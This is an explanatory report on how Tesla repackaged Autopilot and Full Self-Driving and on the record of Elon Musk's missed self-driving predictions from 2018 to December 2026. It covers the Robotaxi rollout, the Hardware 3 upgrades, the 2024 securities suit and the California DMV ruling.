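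About a month later, Tesla dropped Enhanced Autopilot and divided its features between a basic package called Autopilot and a revived FSD option (Stumpf, 2019, *Tesla Puts Full Self-Driving Back on the Menu*).

| Function | Package until October 2018 | Package from March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control | Enhanced Autopilot, $5,000 | Autopilot, $3,000 |
| Navigate on Autopilot, lane changes, automatic parking and Summon | Enhanced Autopilot, included in the $5,000 | FSD, $5,000 on top of Autopilot |
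| Traffic lights and city streets | FSD, $3,000 on top of Enhanced Autopilot, not yet available | FSD, promised for later in 2019 |

Buying everything with a new car cost $8,000 under either arrangement, but a buyer who wanted Navigate on Autopilot now had to pay that full amount instead of $5,000. FSD buyers could finally use something they had paid for, although Stumpf pointed out that Tesla had sold the same features as Enhanced Autopilot just over a week earlier.

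The change makes Musk's 2018 claim look truer in hindsight. Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot as part of the cheaper package and moved it to FSD only about four months later. In the March 2019 blog post reproduced by Teslarati (2019), Tesla wrote that FSD "includes Navigate on Autopilot". Applied to 2018, that description could suggest that V9 delivered the first FSD feature, as Musk had said it would. Tesla still listed the functions that had originally set FSD apart, such as driving on city streets, as upcoming.

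## Tesla's later dates for full self-driving, up to December 2026

In an interview published in early November 2018, about a week after Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot, Musk said he expected Tesla to reach full self-driving the following year "as a generalized solution", meaning software that could drive on ordinary roads anywhere instead of on a chosen route. A month earlier, when he delayed Navigate on Autopilot, he had called such a solution extremely difficult.

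The table lists five of his later predictions, each with a different target.

| When Musk said it | What he expected | Due by | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | End of 2019 | Drivers still had to supervise, even on highways |
| February 2019 | "Feature complete" self-driving, from parking lot to destination | End of 2019 | Cars could not stop for traffic lights or turn at city junctions |
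| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service |
| January 2021 | A car that drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | A limited group of owners had a supervised test version |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised personal use in certain areas | End of 2025 | Owners still had to supervise everywhere |

### How the target changed

Musk explained what he meant by "feature complete" in a podcast interview with the investment firm ARK Invest. He said that by the end of 2019 the car would find its owner in a parking lot and drive all the way to the destination "without an intervention", and added, "That is not a question mark." His words did not strictly require unsupervised driving, because a driver can watch the road for a whole trip without intervening. Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company that scored 151 of Musk's public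 predictions about Tesla, did require unsupervised driving and marked this prediction as missed. Musk would have missed it even with a driver supervising, because Tesla had not yet released basic functions for city driving. In January 2020 he said the cars would be feature complete in a couple of months.

At a Tesla presentation in April 2019, Musk said the company would have a million robotaxis "next year for sure". Tesla would turn customers' cars into taxis with an over-the-air update, though he acknowledged that regulators would not approve them everywhere. A year later he still thought the software would be ready in 2020 and called regulatory approval "the big unknown". Hudson Labs notes that, besides lacking approval, the cars still needed a driver to supervise them.

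In January 2021, Musk shifted from predicting what the car could do to predicting how often it would fail. Failure rate is the standard that matters for unsupervised driving, but it is hard for outsiders to check, and there was no agreed public benchmark. He again predicted human-level driving or better for 2022 and 2023.

By 2025 Musk was promising self-driving in fewer places. In April he proposed an "acid test", whether an owner could fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination, and was confident that Tesla would pass it in many US cities by the end of the year. In July he expected unsupervised personal use only "in certain geographies". Limiting the area lowered the goal from Level 5 to Level 4 on the SAE scale. Tesla missed this target too, although it was much easier than the general solution he had expected in 2019.

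### What Tesla released

In April 2020 Tesla gave FSD owners with Hardware 3 a feature that responded to traffic lights and stop signs. At first the car slowed for every light, even a green one, and the driver had to confirm that it should continue. Tesla had not previously given customers any of the main driving functions that originally set FSD apart from Enhanced Autopilot. The feature arrived about 20 months after the August 2018 deadline for V9.

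On 20 October 2020, the date Musk had given eight days earlier, Tesla sent a small group of owners a beta version of FSD that could drive on city streets. Tesla later gave the beta to more owners who scored well on its measure of safe driving, and in November 2022 it opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought FSD. The earliest buyers had waited six years by then, and they still had to supervise the car.

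Tesla opened Robotaxi, its ride-hailing service, in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. It started with about ten cars and a limited number of invited passengers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor, with an emergency stop button.

That same month, a Model Y drove about 15 miles from Tesla's Austin factory to its buyer's apartment building with nobody inside. Musk had predicted the delivery for 28 June, and Tesla met that date. Tesla then put the car back on its supervised software, so the owner could not repeat the driverless trip. One successful drive on a known route is also weak evidence that the software can handle other routes, as Musk had acknowledged about the coast-to-coast drive in 2018.

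In September 2025, Musk expected Robotaxi to operate without safety drivers by the end of the year. In January 2026, Tesla began giving rides in Austin with no safety monitor in the car, though Tesla owned the cars and chose where they could go.

### Robotaxi in 2026

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, listed seven metropolitan areas with a Robotaxi service. Six had unsupervised rides: Austin, Dallas and Houston in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. In the seventh, the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla used its supervised software with a safety driver.

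Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi* that most of the service areas cover only small parts of these cities. The cars keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways, although Musk said in January 2019 that Tesla already had full self-driving on highways. Lambert says Tesla uses safety drivers in the Bay Area because it is unwilling to give California the data the state requires from companies operating above Level 2.

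Musk had aimed to offer Tesla's robotaxi service to half the US population by the end of 2025, but the rollout was much slower than planned. By July 2026, he and his executives were more guarded when analysts asked about it, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

The mileage then rose quickly. In July Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car, out of 2.5 million miles with paying customers. It announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Its third-quarter report put the unsupervised total at nearly 2 million.

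On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not establish in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* whether Tesla had included supervised trips or testing. If every mile was unsupervised, the total had grown by about 20 per cent a week since the end of September. That is close to the growth rate during September, so 10 million unsupervised miles is plausible. But nearly 2 million remains the latest total that Tesla clearly described as unsupervised.

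Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August. In October, Musk declared victory after Tesla's Robotaxi drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo, but Waymo still drives* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Robotaxi nationwide.

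In April 2025, Musk predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. In early December 2026, Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public data and user reports, counted more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's robotaxi fleet, about 0.13 per cent of the million that Musk had expected by the end of 2020. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, which entered service in Austin in September 2026.

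### Customers' cars and the fate of Hardware 3

Tesla now sells the owners' version as FSD (Supervised), and the driver must still watch the road. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese-language report on Tesla's third-quarter results, gives 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67 per cent more than a year earlier. Tesla's count includes people who paid for FSD outright. Nine European Union countries have also approved the software for use with a supervising driver.

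Owners with Hardware 3 are in a worse position because their computer, like the one before it, turned out to be too weak for unsupervised driving. Musk had promised Hardware 3 to FSD buyers as a free upgrade in 2018. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would have to replace it for people who had bought FSD.

As of December 2026, these owners had no date for a replacement. Tesla had instead given them "v14 lite", a reduced version of the supervised software for newer cars, adapted to Hardware 3's cameras and computer. Tesla says it improves how the car handles merges, pedestrians and traffic lights. The driver must still supervise the car.

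Before Tesla's earnings call on 21 October 2026, shareholders voted on questions for its managers. The fifth most popular asked when Hardware 3 owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free. Tesla answered lower-ranked questions but skipped that one, and nobody mentioned Hardware 3 during the call, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). Tesla did not rule out free upgrades on the call, but it left its earliest FSD customers without a plan ten years after it began selling the option.

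### Two forecasts for 2027

Asked by a shareholder when customers' cars would drive unsupervised, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said "somewhere around Q2 next year", with version 15 of the FSD software. He described owners adding their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, which Tesla manages. Lambert points out that such a car would drive itself only where Robotaxi already operates, so owners elsewhere would gain nothing at first. Musk had said in July 2025 that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026, so this date had slipped too.

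Six weeks after that call, on 3 December, Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting that he was 99 per cent confident unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", according to Ehsan's *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026). He said he would be shocked if it did not, but added that regulators would decide when people could use it, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026).

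The caveat is reasonable because each country makes its own rules for driverless cars, but it also makes the forecast hard to check. If a country has not approved unsupervised driving by the end of 2027, Musk can still say the software works there, and there will be no driverless mileage from that country to test his claim.

At the same meeting, Musk was more cautious about selling Cybercabs to individuals. Tesla had said in November that it would do so by the end of 2026, but he admitted to being "a little bit slow" about it because the car has no controls. A Cybercab works only inside mapped service areas, so its owner could not drive it home from anywhere else. Musk also thought it would be dangerous to give the public the tools that Tesla uses to recover stuck cars remotely.

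Musk's record is a reason to doubt the 2027 forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Tesla had no unsupervised service when he made his predictions for 2019 to 2021, and it now has one in several cities. Elluswamy's target requires Tesla to extend that service to customers' cars, and Musk's requires the software to work on every country's roads within 13 months.

### What a court and a regulator decided

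Tesla investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud by making misleading statements about when self-driving would arrive. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were corporate "puffery", or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could file the suit again. The judge did not find that Musk's predictions had been accurate or well founded.

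In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled car buyers. The DMV could have suspended Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but first gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla did, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not impose the suspension.

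### Why the dates kept slipping

Regulation accounts for little of the delay so far, although Musk often names regulators as the uncertain part of a forecast. Texas places few restrictions on driverless cars, yet Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin cars for seven months.

He has also blamed his own optimism. In July 2023 he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," and in October 2024 he admitted to being "a little optimistic with time frames". Scores from Hudson Labs partly support this explanation. Of 11 predictions about autonomy or robotaxis that Musk made from 2019 to 2021, one came true on time, the release day of the first FSD beta. On other subjects, such as factories, new models and sales, 7 of the 32 predictions that Hudson Labs could score came true on time. He was usually too optimistic on those subjects too, but the delays were often short. Tesla delivered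 the first Model S Plaid ten days after one of his deadlines, but the Cybertruck about two years after another.

Hudson Labs' tally counts a prediction as missed even if Tesla delivers slightly late, and it counts a revised date as a new prediction. The tally starts in February 2019, and a widely read online list of Musk's self-driving predictions skips from March to November 2018, so neither includes the V9 tweet. The tweet's phrase "begin to enable" would have been hard to score anyway.

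Ordinary optimism should also fade as a project nears completion. Musk's deadline was about 14 months away in November 2018 and about 13 months away in December 2026.

The difficulty of the problem explains this better. Musk described it himself in May 2017, when he said that nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. If a car crashed on one trip in a thousand, an owner who made two trips a day would go about 16 months between crashes and might well think the software was finished. But if all 1.74 million FSD subscribers made two trips a day in such cars, there would be about 3,500 crashes a day. Software can therefore look almost ready for years while its developers work through rare failures. Tesla also repeatedly found that it needed a more powerful computer, which suggests that it had underestimated the task.

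Musk also had commercial reasons to keep giving early dates. Tesla was selling FSD to people who could not yet use what they were paying for, and Ehsan argues that hopes for autonomy support much of the company's $1.68 trillion market value. Kothari notes that the pay package shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes targets of a million robotaxis and 10 million FSD subscriptions. These incentives do not prove that Musk disbelieved his forecasts, and Tesla has faced lawsuits and promised free computers because it missed them.

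In March 2021, two months after Musk predicted that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than humans within the year, DMV officials asked the company's Autopilot software director, CJ Moore, about Musk's public statements on Level 5. According to the department's memo of the call, Moore told them that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2.
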